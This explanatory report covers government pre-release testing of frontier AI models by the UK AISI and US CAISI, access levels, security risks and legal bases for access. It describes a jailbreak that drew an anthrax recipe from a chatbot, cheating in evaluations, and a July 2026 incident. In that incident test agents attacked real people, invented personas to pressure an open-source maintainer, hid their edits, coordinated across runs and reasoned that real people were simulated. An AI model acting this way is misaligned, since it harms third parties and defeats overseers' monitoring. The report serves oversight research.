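# Government testing of frontier AI models before release, and how evaluators' warnings are received

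## The public bodies that test AI models before release

Public bodies test some frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, before release. They try to bring out a new model's most dangerous abilities, then report what they find to the developer, other parts of government and sometimes the public. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the largest testing team of any government body. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is a much smaller centre in the US Commerce Department. Neither licenses models. AISI has no regulatory power, and CAISI works through voluntary agreements with companies.

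### From training to release

A developer builds a frontier model by training a large neural network on text, code and images, then training it further to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests. The developer saves copies, called checkpoints, during training. Because training may continue after a checkpoint is saved, the checkpoint that an outsider tests can differ from the model released to the public. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* quotes Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, as writing in 2024 that the British institute had tested "a near-final model" of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That description doesn't specify how close the tested model was to the final one.

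The developer's own staff test the late checkpoints for usefulness and danger. They also build the safeguards: refusals trained into the model, filters that scan requests and answers, and checks on who holds an account. When the developer releases the model to customers, it publishes a system card, a report on how it tested the model and what risks it found. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* is more than 140 pages long. Its part on AI systems that do AI research presents a threat model (an account of how the harm could come about), then a threshold, then the test set-up and the results.

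A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own safety framework requires stronger protections. In the system card for its o1 model, OpenAI (2024) rated risks as low, medium, high or critical. Under its rules, it could deploy only models that scored medium or lower after mitigation, and could continue developing only those that scored high or lower. A model with alarming abilities could therefore still be released if its safeguards lowered the score enough, so the launch decision could depend on how good those safeguards were.

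An outside test fits most naturally between the last checkpoints and the launch, and that gap can be short. In the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, the institute sorted its tests by how long they take:

- Automated tests need a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a written report.
- If those turn up something worrying, testers spend another week or two attacking the model by hand and trying harder to draw out its abilities.
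- For a big jump in ability, experts probe the model for several weeks, and may run experiments on whether people do a task better with its help than without.

When a developer hands over a model two weeks before launch, evaluators have time for little more than quick tests. To save time, AISI writes and approves its experiments and drafts the report before the model arrives. It also considered doing most of the work on a "proxy", a model available earlier and sufficiently similar to the final one, but said that how to define "similar" was an open question.

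Testing can continue after release. AISI reasoned that the developer may later connect a model to web search or let customers train it further, and that outsiders may find new ways to get more out of it or bypass its safeguards.

### What a test can measure

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance, usually with the safeguards off. The standard example in computer security is the capture-the-flag task. Testers hide a string of text in a target computer system, give the model some hacking tools, and check whether it retrieves the string. A program can mark the result, so testers can run hundreds of these tasks.

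Propensity is what a model does without being asked. One of AISI's propensity tests looks at whether a model would sabotage AI safety research. A weakness of such tests is that a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere, and AISI studies whether models do this.

Safeguard strength is how hard it is to misuse the version of a model that the public will use. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described four AISI experts asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused, but they then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and eventually it produced a list of materials and a recipe. AISI has found some way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, so the useful measure is how much effort this takes. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security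 Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025), the time AISI's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one model generation and the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement.

The three can vary independently. A model may be very good at hacking but never attack anything unprompted, and refuse nearly everyone who asks it to. Another may have weak safeguards but no dangerous capabilities. So a headline that a model "failed" a government test means little unless readers know which kind of test it was.

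### AISI

Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, announced the institute in November 2023 at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. He told The New York Times that the idea went back to a meeting at Downing Street earlier that year, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said AI's abilities were accelerating faster than even they had expected. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* shows that the institute had begun testing models before release by February 2024.

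In February 2025 the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and explained why in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025). He wrote that the institute dealt with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and did not deal with freedom of speech or decide what counts as bias. It would work with the defence ministry's scientists and with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on defence against cyberattack. A new team would study criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office.

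Kyle maintained that these had always been the priorities, which is mostly right. In 2024 AISI listed its fields as misuse (biology, chemistry and hacking), societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. Its current list still includes cyber misuse, safeguards and autonomy, as well as AI's influence on people's views, which is roughly the closest the old programme came to covering speech. The larger additions are alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend) and control (how to restrain a model that doesn't).

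The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In May 2024 it had a little over 30 researchers. Its website now lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in annual funding and priority use of publicly funded supercomputers. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised another £120 million that October. Pay below the senior leaders goes up to £145,000, which is high for a civil servant but low for an AI researcher. The institute's directors in November 2026 were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

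### CAISI

The Biden administration created the American body as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, hence CAISI. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented this as a break with "censorship and regulations" passed off as national security. The third name, in use by 12 October 2026 in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. (CAISI remains the handier label.)

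After the latest change, the tasks listed on NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost word for word those of 2025, with "SI" replacing "AI". The centre leads unclassified tests of AI abilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also looks for backdoors in foreign adversaries' AI systems. It is also tasked with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments, so one small office both examines the American industry's products and represents its interests abroad. AISI's published remit has no equivalent of the duty to guard against foreign regulation.

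CAISI's budget is small. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is about an eighth of AISI's annual budget, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the centre in law, rename it again and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called his own figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew what the work would cost. The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and in November the head of NIST was filling in.

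Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have set up similar institutes. Several governments also belong to an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare testing methods and have run joint exercises. The network does not clear models for release.

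### Why governments want to look first

Sunak's reason was that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework." A developer picks the dangers it tests for, runs the tests, reads the results and decides whether to sell the product, all while competing with other developers. An outside tester with no stake in the sale can check the company's claims and look for risks that the company did not. But in 2024 AISI wrote that the science was too young for an independent test to certify that a model is safe, and that the value of testing lay in pushing developers to do better.

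That argument supports testing by any competent outsider, such as a university or a non-profit group. The case for a state tester is that governments hold classified knowledge that testers need. To judge whether a chatbot's answer would really help someone build a weapon, a tester has to know which steps are hard and who is trying to take them, and much of that knowledge is classified. AISI can draw on the intelligence and defence agencies for it. CAISI's remit, by contrast, covers unclassified tests, and for anything more sensitive it has to coordinate with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies.

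Testing before release can also give defenders early notice. If a new model can find holes in widely used software, the people who run hospitals, banks and power grids would want to know before the model, or an imitation of it, is widely available. In April 2026, *Open Letter to Businesses on AI Cyber Threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), from technology secretary Liz Kendall and security minister Dan Jarvis, warned company leaders that AI models were becoming able to find software weaknesses and write the code to exploit them, work that once took rare expertise. Two months later a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had used its pre-release access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, "to identify risks in advance" (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Early notice only helps if it reaches the defenders and they act on it, and testing alone doesn't ensure either.

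### The joint tests of 2024, and testing since

The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together. Their first published joint result concerned Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" (quoted in MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results*, 2024) and then shared the results. The tests covered biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) shows that the American team used a language model as the judge when grading the safeguard tests. In the biology tests, Claude had access to bioinformatics software. In *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group making the case for more government testing, took the findings on biology and safeguards as evidence of "significant shortcomings".

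Anthropic released that model on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their report on 19 November. Anthropic mentioned in its launch document, the *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, that the joint test had taken place. OpenAI released o1, the subject of the second test, on 5 December, and the joint report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) came out on 18 December, with a disclaimer and a section on the limits of its results near the front. The institutes tested both models before release but published their findings afterwards, so only the developer and the governments could have used the findings to delay or change each launch.

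The tests have changed a lot since then, mainly because models became too capable for them. On apprentice-level hacking tasks, the success rate rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025, according to AISI. In 2025 a model also completed, for the first time, a task that would require up to ten years' experience. Short exercises are less and less useful for measuring such models. By March 2026 AISI was testing seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model has to carry out a long, multi-step attack from start to finish. AISI also lets models work for longer now, because it found in 2026 that raising the cap on computing power changes their measured ability. A 2024 score obtained under a tight cap may therefore have understated what the model could do.

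Propensity, meaning what a model tends to do, has become more central to AISI's testing. The 2024 reports covered what a model could do and how well its refusals held. In November 2025 AISI published tests of whether several Claude models, including a pre-release snapshot, were misaligned. By September 2026 it was reporting on unauthorised attacks that a model carried out in simulation.

The British and American bodies still work together, though on different models than before. In a joint 2026 report, they assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. NIST's news list for the centre also includes 2026 assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which anyone can download.

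## What early access consists of, and the security risks it creates

Early access is an outside evaluator's use of a model before its general release, and the arrangements vary widely. One tester might spend a week typing questions into a nearly finished chatbot. Another might spend two months with a version whose filters the developer has turned off, read the reasoning the model writes before it answers, and call one of the developer's engineers when something breaks. Both can say they tested the model before release, but the second could find much that the first would miss.

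No standard defines how much access is enough. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the London defence think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) point out that the code doesn't define this access and that companies' policies vary a lot.

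### The parts of early access

When evaluators get a model only shortly before release, they have time only for quick automated tests. These can show that the model solves tasks its predecessor couldn't, but they are much weaker evidence that it can't do something, because a failure may only mean that nobody had time to find the right tools and prompts. Developers also need time to act on the findings. A developer can repair a weak filter if it learns of the problem a month before launch, but the day before, it can only postpone or go ahead. Governments can also block early access. The United States asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release, then reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

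Testers also need to know which version they have. Testing an early checkpoint gives the developer more time to act on the results, but the checkpoint is less like the final product. Behaviour can differ greatly even between models with nearly the same name, so results for one may not hold for another. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through simulated hacking exercises at AISI and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider unconnected with the task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent.

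Access also depends on which safeguards are switched on, above all the filters, which developers call classifiers. Testing with the classifiers on shows what an ordinary customer could get out of the product, while testing with them off shows what the model itself can do, and therefore what a thief or a successful jailbreaker would have. Without tests with the classifiers off, a tester can't easily tell a harmless model from a dangerous one behind a good filter. The tester still needs tests with them on to learn how good the filter is. Switching off classifiers doesn't remove refusals that the developer trained into the model, so a tester may need a different version of the model to get past those. The EU code provides for access to versions without safety measures "where appropriate".

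How far the tester can see into the model matters as well. Hurel and colleagues use three levels:

- Black-box access lets the tester send prompts and read answers, with only basic documentation.
- Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inside. It can include the raw reasoning text, the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and the chance to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the tester's own data.
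- White-box access opens up everything: the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), the activations (the values it computes while handling a request), the training data and the developer's internal documents.

Testers who can't read a model's reasoning text can miss important differences between models. In simulated exercises at AISI, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 both delivered malicious code in 0 per cent of runs, so a tester who saw only their actions would have given them the same result. But Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that such an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a model that holds back for practical reasons might attack more often where attacking is easier.

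Reasoning text is imperfect evidence because the model under test writes it. Activations may provide a check, since they don't depend on what the model writes down. AISI was already working on such "white box" methods in July 2025. A government that held the weights could also run the model on its own machines and keep its test questions from the developer. Sending questions to the developer's servers may reveal them, which is a problem if they rest on classified knowledge.

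Access also comes with an allowance of computing power, and a small allowance can lower a model's score. Finally, the developer's engineers can help by telling testers which settings the model works best with and which weaknesses they have already found. Without that knowledge, a tester may mistake a broken set-up for a weak model.

### The 2025 work with Anthropic and OpenAI

In the clearest public example of deep access, the government bodies AISI and CAISI worked with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 to find weaknesses in the companies' systems so that the companies could fix them. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from that September, says that both companies gave the institute "non-public tooling and safeguard details", but refers readers to the companies' own posts for specifics. It describes the arrangement as voluntary and continuing, intended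 both to teach governments about the risks and to help the developers strengthen their defences.

A tester who knows how a chatbot's safeguards fit together can attack each layer separately and tell the company which one failed. An outsider who gets a refusal has to guess whether it came from the model or a filter. Knowing the design also lets the tester check whether the safeguards would still work if it leaked, which matters because a defence that works only while its design is secret isn't much use. But an attack planned with inside knowledge provides less evidence of how an ordinary criminal would fare, so I expect this kind of access to be more useful for repairing safeguards than for estimating everyday misuse.

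AISI has since gained access to the internal monitors that frontier AI companies use to watch for misbehaviour by AI systems. Ordinary customers cannot test these monitors. In July 2026, AISI published early lessons from attacking them.

### Customers, hired testers and auditors

Companies often let favoured customers try a model before launch. These customers want to know whether it is useful and reliable. They normally use it with the safeguards on, and nobody asks them to make it do the worst thing it can. They may discover a dangerous ability by accident, but it would be strange to rely on this.

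Paid red-teaming is closer to what AISI does. A developer hires specialists to attack its model, perhaps with the safeguards off and with as much access as a government would get. But the hired team works to the developer's brief and reports to the developer, while a government institute can choose which dangers to test for and share the results with the agencies that defend hospitals and banks. I wouldn't overstate this difference, since AISI also depends on the developer's permission.

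A full audit covers more than the model. It examines whether the company followed its own safety framework, how well it protects the model's weights, and who approved the launch on what evidence. Testing the model can't answer these questions. For example, a model could be very bad at hacking while its weights are kept on a badly protected server.

### Hard cases for the definition

The definition of early access depends on the word "release", and this causes trouble.

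By the time outsiders get a model, the company's own staff may have been using it for weeks to write code, with access to valuable systems. A test before public release can therefore come after the risks from internal use have begun. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge "during AI development itself". Testing just before launch still makes sense if the worry is that a customer will misuse the model, but if the worry is that the model will misbehave on its own, the test should come before the company puts it to work.

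If a developer gives a model to fifty chosen firms and never releases it to anyone else, every test of it counts as early access on a literal reading, even though an employee at one of those firms could misuse the model today. It's more informative to say which kind of use a test came before. In its account of a security incident in August 2026, the institute distinguished between deployment inside AI labs, to trusted partners and to the public, and I think a report on early access should do the same.

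Testing an early checkpoint that the developer later improves counts as early access, but only to that checkpoint. The results usually give a rough minimum for the released model's dangerous abilities, since further training tends to add ability. Its safeguards and behaviour may be better or worse than the tests showed, because the developer may fix problems or introduce new ones.

Open-weight models are the clearest case outside the definition of early access. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download them. AISI and CAISI tested one such model, Kimi K3, only after its release, and published their preliminary assessment in July 2026. According to AISI's summary, Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models on hacking. Testers of an open-weight model have better access in some ways than they get before a closed model's launch, because they need nobody's permission,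 have no deadline and can examine the weights. But their findings can't delay the release, and the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

In 2024 the AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best available. Judged on hacking ability alone, Kimi K3 would not have met that standard, but such models are still worth testing. AISI found in July 2026 that two other open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap holds, early access to a closed model also gives governments a rough idea of what anyone will be able to download within a year.

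### Leaks, theft and the Access–Risk Matrix

Any access that helps a tester could also help someone who steals the tester's password. Developers cite this risk when they restrict access, and it is a reasonable concern. In February 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and the model's weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

The Access–Risk Matrix, published by Hurel and colleagues in May 2026, rates how much each kind of access contributes to each security risk. Its rows are kinds of access and its columns are risks. A high rating means that the access is a primary mechanism for the risk, so an attack would be significantly harder without it. Medium means that the access helps the attack meaningfully, and low means that it contributes little or indirectly. The table below shows part of the matrix, with a dash where there is no rating.

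| What the evaluator can reach | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering with it | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to prompts | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Internals, with power to change them | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
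| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

The power to change a model's internals ranks as the most dangerous kind of access, because an attacker could remove the safety training or plant a backdoor. But even someone who can only ask the model questions could steal part of it by distillation, which means collecting a great many of its answers and training a copy on them. Test results are also sensitive, because a list of the attacks that worked is as useful to an attacker as it is to the company.

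The matrix also covers stolen credentials and accounts that stay open after the work has finished, two problems that affect nearly every kind of access. The remedies are ordinary computer security measures, such as hardware keys, logins that expire automatically, and secure machines from which nobody can export the weights. The matrix makes developers responsible for the technical controls, and developers and evaluators jointly responsible for most of the rest.

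I find the matrix useful as a checklist, but I wouldn't rely on its ratings. They are based on published research, three workshops and consultations, with 39 experts in all, and the paper describes them as indicative. Google, one of the companies whose models outsiders want to test, supported the project. The matrix covers only closed models and non-government evaluators, so it applies to AISI by analogy. It also rates prompting a model as creating a high risk that someone will bypass its safeguards, which is a little odd because bypassing them is a safeguard tester's job. The danger is that the tester's method then leaks.

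Hurel and colleagues distinguish deliberate attacks, honest mistakes and misbehaviour by the model itself, but leave a larger gap by concentrating on the first two. Within three months, AISI had a serious incident involving misbehaviour by a model.

### The incident of July 2026

In late July, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two of its cyber ranges (simulated networks). The models worked as agents, taking many steps on their own with tools, and had to break into the networks and retrieve a hidden string. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents open internet access, partly so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

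In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment.

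Agents in separate runs also helped each other. One left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol picking up an access token that another company's agent had left exposed.

AISI correctly wrote that the "overwhelming majority" of the 122 runs went as intended, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five, did not. AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet, so the incident did not involve a model breaking out of an isolated environment.

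The behaviour began on 25 July, but no system monitored the runs in real time. The institute's security team noticed it on 28 July, when general monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. It found no resulting real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

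AISI gives several causes for what went wrong. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. In others the agent had everything it needed and still misbehaved. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but didn't specify how they were allowed to use the internet. AISI also accepted some blame because it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

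AISI had reasons to revisit it, some from its own researchers. In April it reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running untrusted software) had worked out the institute's name and the identity of a staff member. On 21 July, four days before the unsanctioned runs began, it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Other testers had a different kind of accident that summer. Irregular, a security firm that tests models for OpenAI, ran exercises that it wrongly believed were cut off from the internet. The made-up name of one target matched a real domain, so a model broke into a real website. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, all in tests built by one partner whose environment was mistakenly connected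 to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. The company then searched roughly 481 million and found nothing else as serious.

### What AISI paused and changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. Anthropic also suspended outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for "several weeks" after the cases involving its partner, according to a news report carried by the radio station WDEZ. A security failure at one evaluator can therefore lead to other evaluators losing access.

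The institute promised three changes in August, and on 1 October it announced that it had made them:

- Staff must now justify giving agents internet access, which used to be the default in these tests, and finer controls limit what agents can reach.
- Monitoring follows an evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the task.
- Test designers assume that a capable model may go beyond its instructions, and limit in advance what it could do. They also check that the task is solvable by the intended route.

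AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) credits the NCSC with supporting the work. It calls the changes a first phase and says that "most" testing could resume, so some still couldn't. AISI had said in August that it wanted METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident independently, but in late October it was still arranging for METR to receive the transcripts. It had also promised to audit its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed.

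The changes fit advice from others. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, quotes the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, as warning against relying on detection after the fact. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) tells organisations not to depend on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards to contain an agent. It recommends credentials that expire quickly and emergency shutdown procedures that staff have tried.

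Testing a model without internet access may understate what it could do in the hands of a real attacker, who would have that access. AISI hopes that finer controls will keep most of the realism. The other option is to simulate the internet, but a model may notice the simulation.

### What the October inquiry found

In August AISI couldn't say whether the agent had known it was dealing with real people. In its reasoning, the agent called the people it attacked "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues investigated this over the following months, and AISI announced their findings on 23 October.

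A model can hold only so much text at once, so on a long task it periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. In their main experiment, the researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added statements that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue, while another program simulated responses from the outside world so that nothing could reach the real internet. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would hurt anyone and whether it was within the task.

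With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but even with sixteen it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. That result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were the only models with a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

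Mythos 5's reasons were poor. It often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they tested. Every invalid argument they observed supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, a conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task.

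I think there is a good case that Mythos 5 didn't simply misunderstand its situation. If it had, it should have stopped once it had the facts, and it mostly didn't. The explanation of its motive is less certain, because the researchers had no details of how Anthropic trained the model and relied heavily on its own reasoning text. An edited summary is also a strange place for an order. The researchers acknowledge that limits on a task would normally come in the developer's or user's instructions, and that a model might give those more weight.

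In the wider set of simulated exercises, which put each of eight models through 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 had the highest rate of bad behaviour at 60 per cent, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 32 per cent, Opus 4.8 at 8 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7. Anthropic's models newer than Mythos 5 were all at 1 per cent or below. This may be progress, but those models also suspected much more often that their behaviour was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in its reasoning in only 2 per cent of runs. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, so its attacks are weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet, although they still broke the rules of the task. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it's in a simulation. This seems right to me after July, when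 Mythos 5 said that real people were simulated.

The inquiry needed unusually deep access. The researchers had the full reasoning text of every model, with the cyber classifiers off, and AISI and Anthropic agreed terms under which a few people at each organisation could read the unredacted transcripts. Anthropic had concluded from a similar incident of its own that its after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning contained an innocent explanation for its actions. AISI's new monitoring could make the same mistake in a live test if it relies on such explanations, so the limits on what an agent can reach have to hold even when monitoring flags nothing.

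## Who decides whether a government may test a model

Usually the developer decides. Before release, a model runs only on computers that the developer controls, so a government needs the company to grant access. The company may do so out of goodwill, because it signed a voluntary agreement, because officials apply political pressure with government contracts or export rules as implicit leverage, or because a law requires it. These four bases differ mainly in the consequences of refusing, which range from almost none where access rests on goodwill to possibly a large fine where a law requires it.

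Some of these arrangements provide for a government to test the model. Others only call for the company to hire an outside tester, and several only require it to publish documents and report accidents. A company can comply with most of them without AISI or CAISI testing its model.

### Goodwill in Britain, signed agreements in America

AISI's access to models depends on the developers' goodwill. The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025, but these are not legally binding. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a guide for clients of the law firm Skadden, describes the British government's role in testing as "more institutionalized" than the American one. That is fair if it refers to staff, money and routine, but it doesn't mean that AISI is entitled to access.

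Outsiders can't easily tell how willingly companies still cooperate. In January 2026 the government was asked in a parliamentary question whether AISI had the same early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as it had to Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied in a written answer (Hansard) that the government doesn't give "a running commentary" on which models it can test, because of commercial and security sensitivities. So if a company refuses access, the public will probably find out only if the company or a newspaper reveals it.

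CAISI has signed voluntary agreements with AI companies that provide for government testing. Its predecessor signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, for access to major new models before and after release. The parties later renegotiated them, and CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Refusing a test is more awkward for these companies than it is in Britain, because they would be going back on a promise, but they still wouldn't be breaking any law.

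### Pressure from Washington

On 2 June 2026 President Trump set up another route by signing Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). As Levi and colleagues explain, agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. After that the model goes to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

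By its own terms, the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance, and it sets no penalty for staying out. But Levi and colleagues warn that a company that stays out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early help from federal cyber programmes or being chosen as a trusted partner. A legal note on Mondaq suggests that taking part may be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that refuses risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

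Only a small group can check this, because the detailed framework is secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework met its 1 August deadline, but that the White House wouldn't disclose what was in it or who had seen it. It was still unpublished in September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, calls the system "de facto" licensing.

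There is some evidence for that label, though much of it is anonymous. In July 2026, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and other bodies could use the newest models, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. It also reported that the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official, also unnamed, told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be accurate if officials make requests that companies prefer not to refuse. A real licensing system would at least have published rules and allow companies to challenge a refusal in court.

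On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), it asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

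- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure problems get fixed

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026) interpreted the terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, written for the news site Axios.

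The accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed to some on 3 December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The Next Web's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies made a weaker commitment on board committees. Each "will aim" to have its committee meet by the same January date, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026).

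The accord counts as political pressure even though companies signed it, because only the White House's continuing interest holds them to it. It gives no government a right to test anything. Each company hires its own auditor to check its controls, and the auditor could do this by reading procedures and logs without ever trying to make the model do something dangerous. Neither the accord nor the CAISI agreements cover every company. Microsoft, for example, has an agreement with CAISI but isn't one of the accord's six signatories.

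### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving a government the legal right to test a model. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models themselves, including through adversarial testing. It also lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model and demand access to it, whether through an interface or to the source code itself. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began in August 2026 under the Act's timetable.

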